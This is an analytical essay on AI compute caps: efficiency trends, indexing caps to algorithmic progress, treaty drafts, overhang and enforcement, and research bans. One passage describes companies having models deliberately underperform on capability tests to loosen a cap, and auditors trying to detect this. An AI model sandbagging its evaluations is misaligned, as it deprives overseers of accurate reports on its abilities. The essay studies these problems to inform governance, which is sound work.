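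Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in relative terms before the break, and has risen by about 17% a year since.

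This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. In a simple scaling law, the loss above the unavoidable minimum E shrinks as a power γ of effective compute, C × S. It follows that

rate at which loss falls = γ × (L − E) × (growth rate of C + growth rate of S)

The data show only growth in effective compute, which is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of each model, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. If effective compute used to grow 1.5-fold a year and its growth rate has risen sevenfold, it would now grow about 17-fold a year (1.5^7). The curve would look the same whether training compute was growing tenfold a year and efficiency 1.7-fold, or training compute was only doubling and efficiency was growing 8.5-fold.

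The formula makes the acceleration more impressive in one respect, because steady growth in compute and efficiency should make loss fall more and more slowly as L − E shrinks. So something must have changed in 2026, though it could have been compute, algorithms, data or several of these.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human research and used chips it already had for larger runs. Spreading the improvement evenly from February 2024 to November 2026 would give a fall of about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old pace. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default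 explanation, but doesn't claim to know that it is right. If it is, the present pace probably won't last.

The chart itself is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and another splits it into 90, the second has a higher loss per token even when both predict the passage equally well. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

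The chart shows more clearly that loss leaves out some gains in capability. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more useful. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in response to Pachocki. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

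Conversely, the sharp break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in the ECI. METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to an AI-written news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR had reviewed this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

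### Why there may be no single rate

Better data alone may not narrow the range of estimates, because efficiency gains differ from task to task. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated with reasoning models on three of the four capability measures it examined. The exception was based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The single scale in the Rosetta Stone study hides similar differences. It underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a programming benchmark and several Gemini models' scores on a benchmark that involves recognising places in images.

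Some innovations help more in larger training runs, so any claim that algorithms improve by a certain factor a year must also state the compute level it applies to. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether gains depend on scale in real models but had too little data, so their estimate assumes the same gain at every scale.

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and a gain of 10 times a year would make it about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that design changes alone could explain this, since the two designs aren't that different, and suspects that better data and larger training runs account for much of it. Distillation adds to the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, but companies often don't disclose how they trained a model, and even o3 may have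 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Post-training is a bigger gap in the evidence, because companies publish too little about how much compute it uses for anyone to estimate a trend. A model's score also depends on the prompt, the tools it can use and how long it reasons. By Ord's rule of thumb for inference, a model that reasons ten times as long could look five times as efficient to train, even if its developer had not improved pretraining.

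## Tying a compute cap to measured algorithmic efficiency

A fixed compute cap allows more capable AI every year, because developers keep getting more out of each operation. An indexed cap would counter this by falling as algorithmic efficiency rises. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the idea for thresholds that trigger government oversight. If regulators lowered such a threshold as fast as efficiency improved, it would keep applying to the same level of capability, and so would a binding cap lowered at the same rate.

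### The formula

Let C₀ be the cap at the start, and A(t) be algorithmic efficiency at time t relative to the start. To hold permitted effective compute constant, a regulator would set the cap at

C(t) = C₀ ÷ A(t)

If efficiency triples every year, a cap equivalent to 900,000 of today's chips falls to 300,000 after one year and 100,000 after two. A regulator who wants to allow some progress can multiply by G(t), the permitted growth in effective compute:

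C(t) = C₀ × G(t) ÷ A(t)

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and permitted effective compute doubles, the cap on physical compute falls by a third each year. A fixed cap is the special case in which permitted effective compute grows at the same rate as efficiency, so the pace of software improvement determines how much effective compute companies get.

The formula applies to a cap counted in operations. If the cap counts chips, it also has to fall as chips get faster. If it limits the share of a company's compute used for research, it also has to fall as the company's total compute grows. For example, if total compute quadruples and efficiency triples in a year, a 15% research share must drop to 1.25% to keep effective research compute constant.

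### When the figure is wrong or late

Suppose efficiency rises tenfold a year but the regulator assumes it rises threefold. After two years, the regulator has cut the cap by a factor of 9 while efficiency has risen by a factor of 100, so the cap permits about 11 times as much effective compute as intended. After three years, it permits 37 times as much. If efficiency instead triples each year and the regulator assumes tenfold growth, companies are left with only 9% of the intended effective compute after two years.

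Measurement also takes time. If the regulator knows the growth rate only up to some earlier date and sets the cap by the efficiency measured then, permitted effective compute is too high by the amount efficiency has grown since:

| Growth in efficiency | One month late | Six months late | One year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 1.1 times too high | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 10 times a year | 1.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
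| 60 times a year | 1.4 times | 7.7 times | 60 times |
| 3 times a month | 3 times | 729 times | about 530,000 times |

At a steady growth rate, the excess from a delay stays the same from year to year, whereas the excess from a wrong rate compounds. A regulator could correct for a delay by extrapolating the recent trend, but the correction would be too small if progress was accelerating, as it would be in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

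Delay in updating the index matters especially if the cap covers the compute that runs automated researchers. In the growth equation for fully automated research, a perfectly up-to-date index makes C fall exactly as fast as S rises. Research effort, C × S, then stays constant, and the growth rate becomes r × C₀ ÷ S^(1/r). This rate falls as software improves, whatever the value of r, so progress can't accelerate. At r = 2, ten doublings of efficiency would take almost nine years, compared with 3.3 months under a fixed cap that started at the same level. By the end, the company would do its research on about a thousandth of its original chips.

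In the same example, the ten doublings still take about eight years if the index is one month late. An index that is three months late barely delays them, because six happen before the first cut and the other four follow within about ten days. The model leaves out improvements in the researchers' ability, so even a perfect index might not prevent acceleration in reality. Still, the example suggests that an index could restrain the feedback loop far better than a fixed cap if the regulator could measure efficiency within weeks.

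Indexing a per-run threshold would do much less to the loop, since companies could still use all their chips for automated researchers and experiments.

### What a regulator would need

Efficiency relates capability to compute, so the regulator needs reliable figures for both. It would need access to unreleased models, because a company may use a better model internally for months before releasing it. It would also need their training records, including the compute that went into any larger model whose outputs served as training data. *The Closing Window* recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities and suggests going further with outside audits or resident inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants.

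The regulator also has to decide when to test a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. An index based on tests run right after pretraining would leave out these gains.

The test has to stay informative for years, which few benchmarks do. Training loss changes more smoothly and is harder to manipulate, but it misses much of what reinforcement learning adds. Heim and Koessler suggest that a standard basket of benchmarks could eventually make effective compute something like the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. The regulator would have to replace tests that are no longer informative, much as statisticians replace outdated goods in a price index. It could run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so that switching tests wouldn't be mistaken for a change in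 efficiency.

An index also needs a fixed reference scale. "Three times as efficient" means little unless the regulator specifies the old model, the test and the amount of compute, since some innovations help more in larger runs. The regulator could preserve an old training recipe and have developers train a model with their newest recipe using the same number of operations. This would use some compute, but the regulator could repeat the comparison on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a suitable release.

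The right measure of A depends on the cap's purpose. A cap meant to slow the leading company should track progress at the frontier, while one meant to keep an existing dangerous capability out of everyone's reach should track the catch-up rate, which is often faster.

Companies would have a strong incentive to make their models look worse, because a lower score means a lower A and therefore a looser cap. The AI Futures Project proposes using some private benchmarks and giving auditors the results for internal models. It thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the models further on AI research tasks, which might reveal hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to fail. It seems plausible that these methods would catch a crude attempt, but Heim and Koessler note that proving a model lacks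 an ability is difficult.

Checking effective compute may require more proprietary information than checking raw compute, and publishing the results could reveal how far a company's algorithms had advanced. Confidential reports would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for outsiders to check the regulator's figure.

Finally, someone needs the authority to change the cap quickly. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that regulators should review compute thresholds at least every couple of months, and perhaps more often if efficiency improved faster. If efficiency tripled every month, it would rise ninefold between reviews held two months apart.

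For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation at the time, though they considered it a promising measure and useful inside companies. Published estimates of efficiency growth still vary too widely to support a legal limit.

### The adjustment rules in existing proposals

Existing rules mostly leave the size of each adjustment to officials. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler point out that the two have different effects. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more capable, while better chips only make the same training run cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold.

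*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty co-written by Andrea Miotti, recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute over time because algorithms improve and people find better ways to prompt models. Its members would meet at least once a year to review the limits, and a future international agency would adjust them. If the limits changed only at these meetings, permitted effective compute could grow threefold between reviews at the lowest of the common estimates of progress, and sixtyfold at the highest.

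The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow a much faster response. The head of its technical body could change the training limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and either of the council's initial members, the United States and China, could veto it.

To decide when the limits need to change, the technical body would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It could request copies of a model during and after training, test what they could do, and pause the run if the results were worrying. It would also watch for new prompting methods that made old models more capable. But the monitored runs could use only approved techniques, so they would reveal little about algorithms developed in secret. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on banning most algorithmic research to keep A from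 rising, and treat adjustments to the limits as a backup.

The AI Futures Project would adjust the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research according to measured capabilities. The measure could be something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with more weight on dangerous skills such as automating AI research. The government would raise these minimums if capabilities rose too fast, whatever the cause, so it wouldn't have to separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute. But it would be reacting to progress that had already happened, and cutting compute for capabilities research may take months to affect new models.

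Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests two ways to avoid slow decisions. Governments could forecast progress and set a schedule in advance that tightens or loosens the limits automatically unless officials intervene. They could also set up circuit-breakers that automatically impose restrictions once a measurement crosses a threshold. To detect a software intelligence explosion, Calero would combine several signals, including how much AI raises researchers' productivity, the share of compute used to run AI for internal research, and the growth rate of capability scores.

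A preset schedule works even if nobody can agree on the latest measurement, but if the forecast is wrong, the error compounds as in the earlier example. A circuit-breaker could correct a bad forecast. Basing its trigger on several signals makes it harder for a company to game, although a rule that required all of them to agree might act too late.

### A low cap or a capability limit instead

The main alternative to indexing is to set the initial cap so low that developers can't reach dangerous capabilities for a long time. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to braking hard when driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. A low cap doesn't require regular estimates of efficiency, and companies know the rule in advance. But it rules out useful and probably harmless models from the first day, and it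 still weakens as algorithms improve. At the highest estimate of efficiency growth, even a hundredfold margin lasts about a year.

MIRI also thinks forecasts from scaling laws might become reliable if a halt effectively stopped progress in algorithms and data. Governments could then start with a wide margin and reduce it once they had evidence that efficiency had stopped rising.

Direct limits on capability would apply however a developer had reached that capability, so nobody would have to calculate A. But a dangerous model may already exist by the time anyone can test it, and *The Closing Window* says that verifying a developer has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem. It also warns that benchmark scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

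One variant would limit the capability of models that companies use for AI research. The AI Futures Project mentions a ban on using any model above a given capability score, which could stop a new model from speeding up research even after it had been trained. The group thinks a permanently fixed limit would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

Indexing has the same problems as capability testing, because estimates of efficiency depend on those tests. But it lets the regulator use results from existing models to restrict the next training run before it starts. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend using compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide what further measures a model needs.

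An imperfect index can still be useful. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, effective compute grows 100-fold in two years under a fixed cap, but only 11-fold if an index that assumes threefold growth cuts the cap to a third each year. The best combination is probably a low initial cap that falls at least as fast as a conservative estimate of efficiency growth, with capability tests that can trigger further cuts. Regulators could also assume fast progress until companies supplied records showing otherwise. This would encourage disclosure but could be very harsh. If efficiency tripled in a year and the regulator assumed sixtyfold growth, companies would have only 5% of the intended effective compute.

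Permitted capability doesn't have to stay constant, either. Heim and Koessler point out that society may get better at managing the risks of a given model, in which case the compute cap could fall more slowly than efficiency rises, or even go up.

### Who pays when the cap shrinks

A shrinking cap forces companies to leave idle some of the chips they have already bought. If efficiency triples annually and the cap covers all uses, a company with a million chips could use about 333,000 after one year and 37,000 after three. If it had planned to run them all for four years and the cap was cut at the end of each year, it would get only 37% of the computing time it had paid for.

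The loss to customers could be smaller. If serving a model became three times as efficient each year, a company could provide the same service with a third of the previous year's chips. But training efficiency, which the index measures, may improve faster than the efficiency of running models, and then service would shrink. If the cap covers only research, companies can use the surplus chips to serve customers, as long as there is enough demand.

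Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments wouldn't have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay privately owned but would be monitored, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Owners would need approval to transfer chips, and even broken chips would remain under supervision until inspectors certified their destruction. If the United States seized chips outright, the Constitution would require compensation. It is less clear whether owners could claim compensation for chips they kept but weren't allowed to use.

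If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off. *The Closing Window* treats this as a last resort because it would also end the income from running existing models.

Tightening the limit could also affect small owners. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the minimum cluster size that needs monitoring would have to fall threefold every year to provide the same assurance. Their starting limit of 16 H100s would drop below two after two years and below one after three, so the rule would eventually cover someone with a single chip.

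Switching chips off also leaves them available for later use. The AI Futures Project warns that a large stock of compute kept out of capability research could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

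## How long a cap could hold

A compute cap creates an overhang, which is capability that would quickly become available if someone lifted or broke the cap. Part of the overhang comes from chips the cap keeps out of AI research. The rest comes from algorithms and chip designs, which can keep improving while the cap is in force.

A fixed compute limit becomes cheaper to break over time, and the reward for breaking it grows. Suppose the law forbids a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 30% of peak performance and $2 per chip-hour, such a run costs about $1.9 billion. If each year algorithmic efficiency triples and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, a developer could produce an equally capable model for about $31 million three years later. A developer who still spent $1.9 billion would get about 60 times as much effective compute.

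### Why a short pause may add little time

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses overhang to argue against short pauses. Calero thinks preparation does the most good within a "critical window" of capabilities, when AI is close to a dangerous level but hasn't reached it, because safety researchers could then run realistic experiments and get the most help from AI. A six-month pause on large training runs before that window only delays its start, and AI then passes through it as quickly as it would have without the pause.

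AI development might even pass through the window faster after a pause. If the window would normally last a year and the overhang speeds progress up by 25%, the window would last less than ten months. Calero expects the loss to be worst when a long or severe pause ends just before the window. If the pause ends much earlier, developers use up the overhang before the window starts, and the pause makes little difference.

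Calero would prefer a slowdown that begins before the window and continues through it, such as a training limit that rises slowly. A full pause could still make sense if the danger appeared abruptly or gave no good warning signs. The argument also assumes that time before the window is worth little, which seems too strong. Governments could use six months to count chips and train inspectors, which would make a later slowdown easier to enforce.

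A large overhang makes any limit harder to enforce, because more companies and countries can afford to exceed it and each would gain more by doing so. Governments would eventually have to let capabilities rise faster or restrict hardware and algorithms, which Calero expects to be very costly.

But an overhang may stop growing, or even shrink, if the cap lasts for years. Chipmakers improve partly through practice and mass production. If a five-year cap on research compute slowed AI progress, demand for new chips might fall and hardware would improve more slowly too. A cap that rises gradually also releases some of the overhang. And progress might taper off on its own as software approaches its limits, so a slowly rising cap could eventually catch up with what is possible.

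Calero adds that AI companies are already short of compute, so customers might use whatever chips a cap frees up, leaving few idle. This would weaken the point about chipmakers, because they would keep their orders, and companies could move the chips back to research if the cap ended. Calero isn't confident about any of these effects, which depend on how the industry responds.

### How governments could lose their hold

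Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines what could make restraint impossible by the time governments want it. The restraint Barnett has in mind is a regime like MIRI's draft treaty.

As dangerous models take less compute to train, such a regime weakens in two ways. Governments have to keep lowering the training threshold in monitored data centres. Small unmonitored clusters also become powerful enough to train dangerous models, which is much harder to fix. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes a thousand times the compute that 16 H100s can supply in two years. By the earlier erosion calculation, a two-year run on such a cluster would be enough after about six years at the lowest of the common estimates of efficiency growth, and after less than two years at the highest.

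Barnett lists 15 developments that could weaken governments' hold and judges how hard each would be to reverse. These are six of them:

| Development | Effect on a cap | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to owners whom governments can't track | More unmonitored compute | Difficult |
| Developers learn to train one model across many distant sites | Small permitted clusters can work together | Difficult |
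| Algorithms keep improving | Dangerous training takes less compute | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Governments have to control inference too | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Restraint costs more | Difficult |
| Countries refuse inspections | Rivals can't trust one another to comply | Reversible |

Several of these problems make the others worse. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch far smaller clusters. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips, and AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train models across distant sites. Regulators could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a competent developer might evade the traffic checks.

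Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they won't be able to recognize a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model can do until someone has trained it. The paper recommends steps that wouldn't halt AI development, such as tracking chips, building location checks into new ones, keeping chip production in a few places, and getting small users to rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. These steps would cost relatively little now and keep the option of a cap open.

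Barnett also thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research. That seems too pessimistic for a cap with a reasonable safety margin. If efficiency triples every year, even a tenfold margin lasts about two years. An estimate of a few months would fit the fastest estimates of efficiency growth, or a case where automated researchers have already sped up progress.

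### The shrinking time to respond

A pause could become harder to sustain as countries added chips, even if algorithms did not improve. The economist Li Gan, whose model of research shares appeared earlier, shows this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026).

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Each divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the leader puts half of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research. During an agreed pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, but they keep building data centres.

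As in the model of research shares, total compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so potential research speed doubles every year. After two years of the pause, each country has 16 times as much compute and could do capability research four times as fast, although its best AI hasn't changed.

Now suppose the follower secretly resumes capability research. Its monthly progress has two parts:

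follower's progress = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second part represents what the follower learns from the leader, which at first supplies 81% of its progress. This contribution fades as the gap closes, which is why the follower needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead at the start of the pause. The follower's own research doesn't fade, and it gets faster as its compute grows. The later the follower cheats, the less time it needs to catch up and the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

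Gan then asks whether inspections could still deter cheating. In the main example, each country values a pause at 2.5, an open race at 1, and successful cheating at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, both countries return to the race. With p as the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay if

1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

The probability of catching a cheat, p, must be at least 32%. With less time to catch one, the countries need more intensive monitoring to reach 32%, which costs more. Neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is its gain from a pause compared with a race.

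| Month of the pause | Research capacity compared with the start | Time for the follower to catch up | Monitoring cost as a share of the gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 12.0 months | 57% |
| 12 | 2 times | 8.6 months | 80% |
| 18 | 2.8 times | 7.1 months | 97% |
| 24 | 4 times | 5.7 months | 120% |

The cost exceeds the gain after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would voluntarily pay for it.

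Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after discovering a breach, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. It lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it. A follower that is only six months behind and has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost.

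The exact dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the countries' values and the monitoring cost for illustration. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of going undetected. The example also treats being overtaken as decisive, even though a leader that restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that outperforms top experts.

The direction of the effect is more convincing. The response time shrinks because installed compute grows, so the choice of cap matters. In this model, freezing both countries' total compute would stop the response time from shrinking, but banning training runs wouldn't, nor would capping the share of compute used for research while the total kept growing. The model also assumes that algorithms don't improve during the pause. If they did, a secret project could catch up even faster.

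### Banning the research itself

Controlling algorithms is harder than controlling chips. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) points out that any compute that escapes a restriction becomes more potent as algorithms improve. This could severely limit how long countries that distrust each other can keep an agreement. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, still supports building the means to restrain AI.

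Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute cap also needs a ban on some research. They worry about steady algorithmic progress, sudden jumps, and the possibility that someone could develop a completely different approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's neural networks.

Article VIII of their draft would restrict research that brings artificial superintelligence materially closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

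- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train powerful models outside monitored facilities or to evade the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

The last item is there partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

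An international Research Controls division would classify this work as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research and couldn't fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance AI's general abilities. The division could redraw these boundaries as the field changed.

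Limits on research would be hard to enforce, because people can develop ideas without large, power-hungry facilities. Scher and colleagues reply that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier progress. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Ending funding and publication would also deter many people, because most researchers want legal careers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. Governments might also refuse to let inspectors see their classified programmes.

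This defence is weakest in a software intelligence explosion, where AI systems do the research. *The Closing Window* accepts that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. Interviews with staff can't reliably show what a million copies of a model are working on. Inspectors would have to check how the chips were being used, so enforcing a research ban would require the same control over inference as enforcing a cap on automated researchers.

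Restricting research would also limit scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues agree that this is normally a bad idea, but argue that it has precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous genetic experiments. These precedents offer limited support, because the US government dropped a 1979 case that could have tested whether the nuclear rule violated free speech, and the biologists restricted themselves.

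An authoritarian government could misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. The draft acknowledges this risk but argues that uncontrolled development is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. It suggests narrow legal powers and multilateral oversight as safeguards.

A research ban would also give up some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, which might still be worth a lot. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, even if AI never improved beyond its present abilities, over the next 20 years it would transform society about as much as the internet did. Scher and colleagues' reply gets weaker the longer a ban lasts. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a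 long delay also prolongs other dangers that better AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

### Open research and controlled data centres

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends keeping research open. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They stop advancing AI in 2035, once it matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

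*Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as central to the plan. Everyone could see roughly everything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. The two governments could then discuss any work that worried them and perhaps ban it. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since they couldn't keep them to themselves.

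In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project relies mainly on controlling hardware. It thinks the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides audit, while other auditors watch the chip factories. It calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off its own intelligence explosion.

That margin depends heavily on algorithms. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for detection. At 30% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁸ operations in under nine months. Davidson and Houlden assume that many operations are enough to train the first AI able to automate all AI research, so the training run alone can't explain a delay of more than a decade. If inspectors found 90% of the chips, the same run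 would take about seven years, and better algorithms would shorten it.

Plan A therefore deliberately slows algorithmic progress and gets most of its improvement from more compute. Secret projects can copy published algorithms but not data centres. One open question in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list that followed the scenario, is how to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, since these would help legal projects but not secret ones.

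A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* thinks this would fail because researchers, if they can communicate freely, would find and publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Controlling large data centres would then achieve little. The critic quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks progress towards human-level AI depends on people experimenting with toy models. Byrnes expects that once they find the right approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train superintelligence. The critic would punish people for spreading new AI research.

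A defender of the plan replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. But that figure covers past progress with neural networks, so it is little evidence about a new approach that might not need large training runs.

Secrecy might not solve the problem either. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could secretly use it and break the agreement. Restricting what researchers may say could also make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that agreements between distrustful countries become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, which is one reason the plan is meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

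Tom Davidson instead criticizes the growing stock of chips, which he calls "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them to capability research if the agreement collapsed. This growth also shortens the response time in Gan's model. The model's main example lasts less than 19 months, while Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. The AI Futures Project says a version of the plan that mainly limited compute instead of algorithms could address Davidson's concern and would be easier to enforce.

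A contributor to *AI 2040* prefers such a version and thinks tight limits on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This is plausible only if scarce compute slows algorithmic research a lot. If efficiency kept tripling every year, it would rise about 14-million-fold in 15 years. If a 90% cut in research compute slowed software progress by a factor of 2.5 to 4, as the simulations suggest, efficiency would rise between 60- and 730-fold. A cap with a thousandfold safety margin could hold despite that increase, as long as nobody discovered a method that needed far less compute. But a hidden cluster of any given size gives its owner a bigger advantage when legal projects have few chips.
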